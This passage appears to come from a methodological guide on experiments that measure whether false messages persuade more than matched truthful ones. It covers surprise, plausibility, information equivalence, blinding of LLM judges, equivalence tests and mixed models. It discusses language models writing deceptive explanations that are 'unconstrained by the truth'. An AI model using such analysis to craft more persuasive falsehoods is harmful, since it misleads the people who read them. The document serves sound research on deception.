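Prior plausibility, or how likely a claim seems before anyone argues for it, affects how far a message can move belief. Aktepe and Heck (2025) show this for repeated statements in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*. In the simplest version of their model, repetition adds the same amount to every statement's underlying plausibility, which has no upper or lower limit. A curve then converts the total into the chance that a person calls the statement true. With the amount they use as an illustration, acceptance rises from 50% to 79%, but only from 2% to about 10% and from 98% to nearly 100%. A false message on an uncertain matter can therefore shift belief more than an equally persuasive truthful message on a nearly settled one.

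Information is novel if the reader hasn't met it before, and surprising if it contradicts what the reader expected. A resident who has never heard of the two cracks may still not be surprised by them if they already think the town neglects its bridges. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found that false rumors on Twitter differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust, and were more likely to be shared. But people may share a rumor without believing it, and the researchers say they can't claim that novelty caused the sharing.

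Surprise may even discourage sharing. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* (Goebel, Susmann and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people were more surprised by information that contradicted their beliefs and less likely to share it. The experiments show little about novelty, because participants did not rate information they had never seen as more novel than information they had just read.

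A message can be emotionally charged because of the facts it reports as well as its tone. "The crack is under the school bus lane" is alarming even though the wording is flat, and the truthful variant may contain nothing comparable. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument in health misinformation than in factual information. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021) also links emotional wording to differences in how true and false rumors spread.

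A liar can be as specific as they like. If the records give only the month of an inspection, a truthful message can say only that it happened "at some point in March", while a false one can use the same number of words to say "at 9:40 on 12 March". A liar can also choose claims that are hard to check, such as a private remark by a retired engineer, where an honest writer might cite a report in the town library. Receivers in most experiments can't check such sources, so a checkable claim can affect them only by making the writer seem confident or open.

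Two messages can also differ in how strongly they support the same conclusion. "The inspector tested all 48 bolts and found none loose" is a better argument that a bridge is safe than "The inspector tested just 12 bolts and found none loose", though the sentences have the same length and certainty. It isn't obvious whether this difference generally favors truthful or deceptive messages. Costello and colleagues point out that true claims may have more and better evidence behind them, but a model free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most compelling.

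Readers judge a source partly by what it claims. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), people rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim from that source, then rated the source again. Some claims were expected, such as that drinking a lot helps a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as that Valium helps one. Expected claims raised the reliability rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. A second experiment replicated the increase (0.51 points), but its evidence for a decrease (0.20 points) was inconclusive.

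One model that Collins and colleagues discuss shows why such a change can be reasonable. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose a reader gives a source a 50% chance of being reliable, then sees it make a claim that seemed only 10% likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the source is reliable falls to 17%. If the claim had seemed 90% likely, the chance would have risen to 64%. A false message and its truthful variant can therefore leave readers with different opinions of the same sender, which will affect how they interpret that sender's next message.

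### Information equivalence

Comparing the two texts can't reveal all these differences, because readers fill in some details themselves. Survey researchers have the same problem when they vary one fact in an imaginary situation. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything in the background. If *Z* is the version a person reads and *B* is that person's background beliefs, the condition is *B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0) for every person. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because reading different versions can itself change those beliefs.

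In the main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months. One group then read a 15-word sentence saying that the country was a democracy and would probably remain one. The other group read a 14-word sentence saying that it was not a democracy and showed no sign of becoming one. Participants reported whether they would support using force against the country.

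To find out what else the sentence had changed, Dafoe and colleagues used a placebo test, which checks for effects where there should be none and is unrelated to a placebo edit. They asked participants about ten features of the country, including its region, wealth, main religion, oil reserves and alliance with the United States. They asked about the country as it had been ten years earlier, to discourage participants from treating these features as results of democracy. The two groups' answers differed significantly on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a richer, mostly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States. Those assumptions, rather than democracy itself, could have made them less willing to attack it.

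Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the differences in participants' background beliefs. Asking participants to think of the situation in general terms did not help. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on religion or oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the outcome. An officer shot at an elected president, and either the president died and the army took power, or the president survived and the country stayed democratic. This story reduced the differences on most features. The main result, that people were less willing to attack a democracy, held in every version.

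A placebo test for the bridge messages could ask both groups how old the bridge is and how many people live in the town, since neither depends on the inspection. If readers of the 2019 message imagine an older bridge in a smaller town, those assumptions may explain part of the gap in belief. The researcher could then add a sentence to both messages saying that the county chooses bridges for inspection by lottery, so that readers have no reason to take an inspection as a sign of a careful council or a dangerous bridge.

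Some differences in background beliefs remained even in another experiment, which described a company that allocated childcare places by lottery. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people who read that they had won may have assumed the company offered more places. The bridge messages should therefore state the odds. Adding more details helps only up to a point, because the combination eventually stops being believable. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials.

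A deception experiment can fail a placebo test without being flawed. If a false inspection report also persuades residents that their council is careful, that belief is one of the lie's effects. Whether to remove that effect depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

### Is surprise a confound or part of the effect?

Whether to match on surprise is the hardest choice, because being able to say something surprising may be one of the main reasons to lie. If false messages persuade because their writers are free to make surprising claims, surprise is a mediator, and matching on it removes part of the effect. But in a study of whether falsity matters apart from surprise, surprise is a confound, and leaving it unmatched inflates the estimate.

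Suppose, with invented numbers, that messages shift belief towards their claims by the following amounts.

| | Surprising | Unsurprising |
|---|---|---|
| False message | 20 | 14 |
| Truthful message | 17 | 11 |

Suppose also that when senders write freely, 80% of false messages are surprising but only 30% of truthful ones are. False messages then shift belief by 18.8 points on average and truthful ones by 12.8. It is correct to report a difference of 6 points across all messages or 3 points among equally surprising ones.

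The argument for using 6 is that the liar chose the surprising content and could do so only by lying. For example, an honest writer can't cite a leaked memo that doesn't exist. Costello and colleagues describe a model promoting false beliefs as "unconstrained by the truth", and holding surprise equal restores part of that constraint. The figure of 6 supports the conclusion that allowing a sender to lie makes its messages more persuasive. Someone deciding whether to restrict a model to true statements would need this figure.

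The argument for reporting 3, the gap between equally surprising messages, is that truths can be surprising too. Honest writers in this example could halve the full gap by finding facts as surprising as the inventions, so attributing all of it to falsity would be misleading. The researcher's choice of topics may also create the surprise. If all the questions have well-known answers, such as the capital of France, every false message will be surprising and every truthful one dull, even though no sender chose this. The figure of 3 supports the narrower conclusion that false messages persuade more than equally surprising truthful ones.

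It therefore helps to find out where the surprise came from, since one experiment can contain surprise from two sources. If it appears when senders are free to choose their content, it is part of the effect of letting them lie. If it comes from the list of topics, researchers should remove it.

However, a researcher who treats every such difference as a confound will have nothing left to measure. As in the example of the two towns, readers who can't detect a falsehood respond only to what they notice in the words. "The effect of falsity apart from surprise" must then mean its effect through other properties of the message, such as plausibility or strength of argument, and researchers should state which of these they allowed to vary.

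Matching true and false messages on surprise may increase the measured effect of falsity rather than reduce it. In the first experiment by Collins and colleagues, unexpected claims made readers trust a source less. If that also happens here, surprising falsehoods succeed despite the surprise, and comparing them with equally surprising truths will show a larger effect.

One experiment can sometimes estimate both figures. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose giving only some participants information about a possible mediator. This can identify the controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment when the mediator stays at a fixed value. In the bridge experiment, half of each group could first read that inspections in this county often have unexpected results. If that removes the surprise from both messages, the gap among these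 readers is the effect apart from surprise, and the gap among the others is the whole effect. Dafoe and colleagues note that the added information in such designs must change only the mediator. A warning about unexpected results might also make readers doubt the inspectors.

### Remedies and their costs

A researcher can measure plausibility before the experiment by showing each version of the claim, without any supporting argument, to people who don't know the answer and asking them to rate how plausible it is. Researchers who study repeated statements already do something similar. Ye and colleagues describe "neutral" statements, which people are equally likely to call true whether they see the true version or the false one.

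Few yes-or-no claims can be matched on how likely the true and false versions seem. Raters who think there is a 70% chance that an inspection happened should think there is a 30% chance that it didn't, so the two versions match only when both are near 50%. Details with many possible values are easier to match, since March 2019 and March 2021 might both seem 20% likely. The researcher has to discard topics on which the false claim sounds much more natural than the truth, and those may be the topics on which deception works best. When the receiver is a language model, the researcher can collect ratings from the same model in a fresh conversation, but the model will often have learned the answer in training if the fact is public.

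Another remedy is to build a set in which the truth is surprising as often as the falsehood. In the invented example, such a set would give the 3-point difference directly. Some truths are surprising, such as that botanists class bananas as berries but not strawberries, but they are scarce, and many are well known because they are surprising. They may also have unusually good evidence behind them, since people would otherwise have rejected them, so balancing a set on surprise can leave the true messages with stronger arguments. And researchers can't get the 6-point figure from a balanced set unless they also know how often real senders write surprising messages.

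Researchers have more control over what surprises readers when they invent the facts. Goebel and colleagues had 226 students read a fictional interview in which a fire chief argued that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Five of the seven pieces of evidence supported the chief's view. The students then read an update that agreed with the interview or contradicted it, so the interview largely determined whether the update would surprise them. A deception experiment could do the same with a fictional town. Half the receivers would read that the town maintains its bridges well, and half that it neglects them, before everyone read either the false message or the truthful one. A message reporting a clean inspection would surprise only those who had read about neglect, and one reporting cracks would surprise only those who had read about good maintenance. The truthful and false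 messages would then be surprising equally often, with no change to their wording.

Invented facts don't remove every prior belief. Even when a bridge is invented, people have opinions about how often towns inspect bridges. The country in the nuclear experiment was unnamed, yet participants thought the scenario much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe.

The larger drawback of invented claims is that they make the experiment less realistic. Receivers know nothing that would help them resist such a claim, cannot check it and have no personal stake in the answer. Goebel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to topics on which people hold strong beliefs, and that their participants' decisions had no real consequences. Real deceivers can also exploit what their victims already believe. A resident who has distrusted the council for years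 may accept a story about a hidden inspection report that a newcomer would reject, and an experiment set in a fictional town would have to create that distrust first. Beliefs will probably shift more on invented topics than on familiar ones, and the ranking of messages by persuasiveness might change too.

Sensitivity analysis estimates, without changing the messages, how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result. In the bridge example, the false message moved readers 8 points further than the same-conclusion variant. Suppose nobody measured surprise, and each extra point of surprise on a seven-point scale raises belief by 2 points. The false message would have to be 4 points more surprising to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely for two messages about a routine inspection. If each point of surprise raised belief by 5 points, a difference of 1.6 points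 would be enough, which is much more plausible.

Lin and colleagues have a more general version. Their limit for the bias from features that a summary of the text omits is *σ* × *ν* × *C*₁ × *C*₂. Dividing the size of the estimated effect by *σ* × *ν* gives their robustness value, the smallest *C*₁ × *C*₂ at which omitted features could explain the entire effect. Suppose *σ*, the standard deviation of the part of readers' ratings that the summary can't predict, is 25 points. If half the messages are false and the summary doesn't help predict which, *ν* is 2. The robustness value for the 8-point gap is then 8/(25 × 2) = 0.16, which *C*₁ × *C*₂ would reach if both were 0.4.

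That number is hard to interpret until the researcher compares it with the influence of a known feature. Lin and colleagues do this by leaving out features they have measured. In the Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, they dropped word categories such as "exercise" and "healing" one at a time. They also hid the drug names, body weights and terms such as "gain" and "loss". Hiding these had the largest effect, but even an omission that strong would not have reversed the sign of their best-performing estimate. In the bridge experiment, the researcher could leave out the number of reasons in each message, if the match on that feature was imperfect. If leaving it out gives a *C*₁ × *C*₂ of 0.03, an unmeasured difference would need a value more than five times as large to explain the gap.

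Passing this check doesn't rule out chance, which could still explain the drug estimate because its confidence interval included zero.

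## Who decides that two messages are equivalent?

Approving a pair of messages requires judging whether the evidence contradicts the false message and supports the truthful one, and whether the messages are alike in everything else, such as length, confidence, clarity and tone. A pair can pass either check and fail the other. Danry and colleagues' black-box example has the honest and deceptive labels swapped, and even a perfect match in wording would not have revealed the mistake.

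The people who check whether each message is true need records and some familiarity with the subject. Different people should judge whether the messages match, because knowing the facts can distort a reader's sense of how a message comes across. Someone who knows that the Mill Street bridge has two cracks may find the message that reports them clearer and more authoritative simply because it is right.

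The two judgements can also differ in reliability. The annotators who checked the inserted reasoning errors in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* judged 88% of the planned changes correct and 79.4% of the resulting edits minimal. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 on whether an edit was minimal but only 0.20 on whether it had damaged the paper. A single verdict on each edit would have hidden this difference. Some edits were ambiguous, such as inserting the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim.

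### Hiding which message is true

Whoever judges whether two messages are equivalent should not know which one is true. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model judge does know, in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They had language models turn small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some facts were real, some were counterfactual (real names swapped into the wrong places), and some were fictional. Model judges then scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each sentence conveyed the supplied facts, whether or not those facts were true.

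When the researchers told one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which kind of facts it was looking at, its scores rose by 0.148 and its agreement with human annotators fell from 0.592 to 0.499. In a repeat run without that information, its agreement fell only to 0.568. The scores of Kimi K3, a better judge, changed too little when it was given the same information to distinguish the change from ordinary variation between runs.

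There are several ways to blind a judge. A researcher can mask the factual details, so that both bridge messages read "Engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge in [date]", although this also hides any difference in how specific the details are. The researcher can also show each message to different readers, who rate it without seeing its partner. Obscure facts help too, because judges often can't tell whether they are true. When Kochelka and colleagues asked their judges to classify the sentences, DeepSeek misclassified 44.7% of the counterfactual ones as factual, and Kimi misclassified 44.4% of the factual ones as counterfactual. At the end, the researcher can ask judges to guess which message was true. If they do much better than chance, either the blinding failed or something in the messages reveals the answer.

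Judges also shouldn't know which verdict would help the study. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators decided whether 328 paraphrased instructions asked for the same task as the originals. Because the annotators were volunteers from the research group, their guidelines gave no hint of which answer would favor the dataset. They finished their judgments before anyone tested a model on it.

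Fact-checkers need a different kind of blinding. They should see only a list of the claims, not the messages, because a confident, fluent message may seem truer than it is.

### Comparing the candidates

| Judge | Best at detecting | Reliability | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | Departures from the design of the experiment | Seldom measured | They know which message is true and want the pairs to pass |
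| Fact-checkers | Claims that the evidence doesn't support | Good where records exist, poor for vague claims | They may find the true message better written |
| Naive readers from the receiver population | How confident, clear and natural a message seems | Varies greatly with the feature | They may favor a message they already believe |
| Language models | Many kinds of difference, in large sets | Depends on the model and the prompt | Order, familiar wording, knowledge of the answer |
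| Automatic measures | Length, readability, shared topic | Identical on every run | Blind to whatever the formula leaves out |

Authors are convenient judges of equivalence, but they are almost never blind. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, one author inspected ten examples of each kind of control edit, such as a switch to British spelling, and found the meaning unchanged every time. That result is believable for spelling, but the same check would be weak evidence for edits to something as subtle as tone.

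Naive readers are the best judges of how a message comes across, because a stray hedge matters only if receivers respond to it. The experiment needs a good number of these readers, drawn from the same population as the receivers but not the same individuals. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had annotators check 4,452 paraphrases by two models for whether they made the requested change, kept the meaning and sounded natural. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 and 0.92 for the two models' preposition changes, but 0.23 and 0.16 for their synonym changes. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so one reader's opinion of naturalness is weak evidence.

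A high agreement rate can be weaker evidence than it looks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that human verdicts on 1,072 pairs of reworded questions matched those of an automatic pipeline 96.9% to 98.0% of the time. As the paper points out, this measures agreement with the pipeline, not between annotators. The annotators checked only rewordings that the pipeline had kept, so an annotator who approved everything would have agreed with it perfectly. The figure also doesn't show how many good rewordings the pipeline had rejected.

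A program is the right tool for checking anything it can count, such as words or hedges. Automatic measures do less well when the property takes interpretation. Chataigner and colleagues compared their filters with human judgments using the F1 score, which is 100 when a filter accepts all the good paraphrases and no bad ones. The score was 91 for rewrites into a formal style but only 54 for changes between active and passive voice.

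Entailment models test whether one text follows from another. Two texts that each follow from the other mean the same thing, so entailment in both directions is the right test for a placebo edit. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combined such a filter with human checks and a rule that all the model judges had to agree. A false message and its truthful variant should fail the entailment test because they make different claims, but they needn't contradict each other. The bridge in the Mill Street messages could have been inspected in both 2019 and 2024, so only the town's records can show that one message is false. If the factual details are masked, testing entailment in both directions can reveal any other claim that only one message makes.

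### Why similarity scores miss a negation

Researchers often measure how close two texts are by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. The usual score, cosine similarity, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adjusts for the overall size of each list. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave nine embedding models the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a close paraphrase and a negated version. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95 for similarity to the original, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. No model scored the paraphrase higher. The results were less extreme across a large set of sentences. Where people had rated two sentences as very similar, the models placed the original closer to its near-equivalent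 than to its negation in 77% of cases. Where people had rated them as only roughly similar, the models did so in about half.

This is because every entry in the list contributes to the total, and most of the total reflects topic and sentence structure, which the word "not" hardly changes. Cao notes that the standard tests for embedding models mostly involve tasks such as search and sorting texts by subject. A search for white horses can reasonably return both "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". The embeddings do seem to contain information about negation, because Cao made the models much more sensitive to it by giving more weight to the entries that separate paraphrases from negations.

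A high similarity score therefore shows that a false message and its truthful variant share a topic, which is part of a good match, but not that one is true and the other false, or that a placebo edit preserved the meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between reworded prompts, well above a common threshold of 0.80. But Cao's nine models all gave the negated polar bear sentence at least 0.93, although scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable. *Prompt Lottery* also had three people judge whether the prompts asked for the same task, and their agreement (kappa = 0.78) is much better evidence of equivalence.

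Language models that answer in words have trouble with negation too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that when a question was negated, recent models repeated the original answer 37% to 71% of the time, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. If a pair differs mainly by a "not", it would be wise to test the model judge first on similar pairs with known answers.

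### How far to trust a model judge

*TPBench* (2026) used a small GPT-5.4 model to judge whether two answers to a factual question were equivalent, and compared its verdicts with human ratings. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, was 0.841, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This test covered only answers to single questions, and a whole message has more places where a judge could miss a difference.

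A judge's mistakes mostly add noise if they are equally frequent for true and false messages. Mistakes that depend on whether a message is true are worse because they bias the comparison. Kochelka and colleagues found this kind of error in Kimi K3, their best affordable judge, even though they gave it no information about which facts were real. It scored factual inputs 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, fictional inputs 0.25 points higher and counterfactual inputs 0.16 points higher.

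The extra 0.19 points for factual inputs is nearly four times the effect the researchers were trying to measure, a difference of 0.049 between factual and counterfactual inputs. DeepSeek's scores for the same sentences differed by 0.177. This discrepancy was hard to see from its overall agreement with people, since 80.9% of its scores were within one point of theirs. Researchers should therefore report the gap between model and human scores separately for truthful and false messages.

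An inconsistent judge can also make mismatched pairs look matched. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and asked again. In 55.4% of cases, the judge chose a different winner. These cases are usually counted as ties, which is harmless enough when the goal is to compare models. But when the judge is checking whether one message sounds more confident than the other, a tie means the pair is accepted as matched.

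Judges that use only a small part of the scale create the same problem. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that two of their ten model judges gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring points of a seven-point scale. A judge like that would rate almost any two messages as equal. *Prompt Lottery* reports that model judges can also change their verdicts when only the wording of their instructions changes.

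A researcher can test a judge with decoys, pairs of messages with a deliberate mismatch, such as two hedges added to one message. If the judge approves the decoys, its approval of the real pairs is little evidence that they are equivalent.

### When one model family writes, judges and receives

Researchers often use the same model to write paraphrases and to judge them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase test questions and, alongside human annotators, to judge whether the paraphrases kept the necessary information. *PTEB* (2025) used one Gemma model for both tasks, then repeated the ratings with judges from three other model families, all of which also rated the paraphrases as close to the originals.

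Models may favor their own writing when they judge it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas". When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. This is a good reason not to let the model that wrote a truthful variant decide whether the variant's claims are true.

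But much of the apparent favoritism may be ordinary confusion. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced a judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. The judge often preferred that answer too, and such uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the experiments they repeated. Chae and colleagues had models choose sets of story ideas from a fixed list, which removed the influence of each model's writing style. Once they excluded two undiscriminating judges and allowed for the quality of the choices, blind judges showed no overall preference for their own. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of attributing it to another model raised its ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points out of 7, so source labels should be removed before anyone judges a pair.

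The results of Awuni and colleagues are more relevant here, because a judge of matched messages has to compare their wording. Judges gave answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same family's answers. Much of this seems to come from familiarity. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

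If one model wrote both messages in a pair, a judge's preference for that model's style should affect both ratings about equally. That preference won't cancel out if a model from the judge's family wrote the truthful rewrite but not the false message.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. A model that changes "may" to "is" unprompted might well miss the same change when acting as a judge. A receiver from the same family may miss it too, in which case the mismatch does no harm in that experiment but could matter with human readers. A judge from the receiver's family is still useful because it is the model equivalent of a naive reader from the receiver population. It is therefore sensible to use a writer from one family, one judge from a second, and another judge from the receiver's own. When the receivers are people, people should make the final decision about whether the messages match.

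### Why "no significant difference" does not establish a match

Researchers often support a match by reporting that a test found no significant difference between the two sets of messages. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, looked for this practice in a journal of language and the brain. They found 86 articles that reported known properties of their materials or participants. In 58 of these, researchers ran significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of the 58 they treated a non-significant result as proof of a match.

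A non-significant result may only mean that the set is small. Danry and colleagues' experiment used 28 pairs. With that many, a paired test has at least an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if the difference is at least about 0.55 times the standard deviation of the within-pair differences. This figure is 2.9 divided by √28, where 2.9 is the cutoff for significance (2.05) plus the margin needed for 80% power (about 0.85).

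In the earlier example about length, the standard deviation was 60 words and every 50 words raised belief by 4 points, so 0.55 standard deviations is 33 words, or 2.6 points of belief. The test would have a one in five chance of missing a mismatch of that size, which would shift belief by more than the 2-point effect of falsehood in the bridge experiment. With thousands of pairs, by contrast, even a difference of half a word can be statistically significant.

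### An equivalence test for length

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the messages differ by too much, and asks whether the data rule this out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests. Here is how it works for 28 pairs with invented word counts:

1. Before looking at the data, set the margin. Here, an average difference of up to 6 words in either direction is too small to matter.
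2. In each pair, subtract the length of the false message from that of the truthful one. Say the differences average 2 words, with a standard deviation of 12.
3. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error: 12/√28 = 2.27.
4. Test against the lower limit: (2 + 6)/2.27 = 3.5.
5. Test against the upper limit: (2 − 6)/2.27 = −1.76.
6. Compare both results with the cutoff for 28 pairs at the 5% level, which is 1.70. The lower test must give more than 1.70 and the upper test less than −1.70. Both do, so the lengths are equivalent within the margin.

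A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, since it runs from −1.9 to 5.9 words, just inside the limits. If the standard deviation had been 20 words, the interval would have run from −4.4 to 8.4. An ordinary test would still have shown no significant difference, but the researcher couldn't have claimed a match.

Sassenhagen and Alday's main objection also applies to equivalence tests. A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a wider population, but the researcher has counted every word in these 28 pairs and knows that the average difference is 2 words. If the claim concerns only these pairs, the researcher need only report that average, the spread and the largest mismatch, and compare them with the margin. An equivalence test is useful for the broader claim that a way of writing messages produces matched pairs, and for features that researchers can only estimate,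 such as how confident a message sounds to a sample of readers.

### Justifying the margin

The result depends heavily on the margin, so the choice of margin needs to be justified. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* treats four versions of a test as parallel because their response times differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations, which it describes as a medium-sized effect. A margin set in standard deviations also gets looser as the matching gets worse. If the length differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 12 words, a margin of 0.6 standard deviations is about 7 words, but if the standard deviation is 60 words, the margin is 36 words.

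When there is no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. For 28 pairs, that would be between 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, which has the same problem.

Medical researchers have a more meaningful standard. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100 mm line. The smallest difference that counts is 9 mm, because patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" at that point.

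The corresponding measure in a deception experiment is the effect on belief. A researcher who expects falsehood to raise belief by 2 points might tolerate a 0.5-point error from differences in length. If a pilot test shows that each extra word raises belief by 0.08 points, the margin is 0.5/0.08, or about 6 words. The pilot estimate will be uncertain, so using the high end of its confidence interval is safer. If the high end is 0.12 points per word, the margin shrinks to about 4 words, and the 28 pairs in the example no longer pass.

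Errors from different features can also add up. If length, confidence and readability may each contribute 0.5 points in the same direction, the total could reach 1.5 points, which is most of the effect under study. It is better to set a limit on the total error and divide it among the features, giving the largest share to the one that is hardest to match.

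## How many message pairs are needed, and how are the results analysed?

An experiment with matched messages samples both the receivers who might read such messages and the message pairs that someone might have written. Pairs vary, just as receivers do. One false message may contain a detail that everyone finds convincing, and another may be about a subject on which nobody changes their mind. A result from one set of 28 pairs may therefore not hold for another 28, even with the same receivers.

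The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about experiments on language. Researchers tested whether their results would hold for new participants but treated the words and sentences as fixed, as if every future experiment would use the same ones. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the problem with an invented test of cat food. For 28 days, an expert gives a cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, and the second recipe seems somewhat more popular. But only seven cats took part, which makes the 56 meals much weaker evidence. Similarly, a study that collects thousands of ratings of 28 message pairs still has a sample of only 28 pairs.

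*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) extends the argument to photographs and other materials, and shows that ignoring either sample can substantially bias an analysis. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* show that, in extreme cases, tests that allow for variation in only one of the two samples give false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

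The main analysis by Danry and colleagues assumed that the errors in nearly 24,000 ratings were independent, but the ratings covered only 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements. Their finding that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones is therefore less certain to hold for other explanations than the number of ratings suggests.

### The limit set by the number of pairs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that falsehood raises belief by 2 points on average, but that the true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 8 points. In about 40% of pairs, the truthful message would then be the more persuasive one. The standard error of the average effect can't be smaller than the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

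- 28 pairs: 8/√28 = 1.5 points
- 100 pairs: 8/√100 = 0.8 points

Adding more receivers can't lower these figures. It makes the estimates for these 28 pairs more precise, but gives no information about how other pairs would have performed. Even with unlimited receivers, an experiment with 28 pairs would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the 2-point effect. An 80% chance requires a standard error of about 0.7, and so at least 126 pairs. Detecting an average effect of 4 points with the same probability would require about a quarter as many.

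Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, say that many researchers assume any experiment will be sensitive enough if it has enough participants. They cite a review of research on how people judge deception, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* mentions simulations suggesting that detecting small effects may require more than 100 stimuli. Reading that many would tire people, so each participant can be given a subset.

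A researcher could also reduce the variation by writing more uniform pairs, for example by making every falsehood a wrong inspection date. But the result would then apply only to falsehoods of that kind.

### A model with two samples

A mixed model is a regression that estimates an average effect while allowing for variation among both receivers and pairs. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be the belief of receiver *i* after reading a message from pair *j*:

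*y*ᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*ᵢⱼ + *r*₀ᵢ + *r*₁ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ + *m*₀ⱼ + *m*₁ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*ᵢⱼ | The version the receiver read: +½ for false, −½ for truthful |
| *β*₀ | Average belief across both versions |
| *β*₁ | The average effect of reading the false version instead of the truthful one |
| *r*₀ᵢ | How much more this receiver believes messages in general than the average receiver does |
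| *r*₁ᵢ | How much more the false version affects this receiver than the average receiver |
| *m*₀ⱼ | How much more receivers believe this pair's messages, in either version, than the average pair's |
| *m*₁ⱼ | How much this pair's effect differs from the average effect |
| *e*ᵢⱼ | Everything else, such as this receiver's particular opinion of this bridge |

The *r* and *m* terms are random effects. The software estimates how widely they vary, usually assuming they are normally distributed around zero. In the statistics program R, with *version* coded as ½ and −½, the formula is `belief ~ version + (version | receiver) + (version | pair)`.

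Suppose that each receiver reads ten false and ten truthful messages, and that each pair's two versions have equal numbers of readers. Then:

Standard error² = (SD of *m*₁)²/pairs + (SD of *r*₁)²/receivers + 4 × (SD of *e*)²/ratings

With standard deviations of 8, 10 and 25 points respectively, the standard errors are:

| | 300 receivers | 3,000 receivers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 pairs | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 pairs | 1.2 | 0.8 |

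Going from 28 to 100 pairs helps more than recruiting ten times as many people.

The most damaging mistake is to include *m*₀ but leave out *m*₁. With 28 pairs and 300 receivers, the software would then report a standard error of about 0.87 instead of 1.74. If falsehood had no average effect, a test at the 5% level would still find one about a third of the time. Barr and colleagues found the same kind of error in their simulations. They recommend choosing the random effects based on the experiment's design and keeping them even when the data show no clear sign of them, because a small experiment may be unable to detect the variation. If the software can't fit the full model, dropping the correlation between *r*₀ and *r*₁ is safer than dropping *r*₁.

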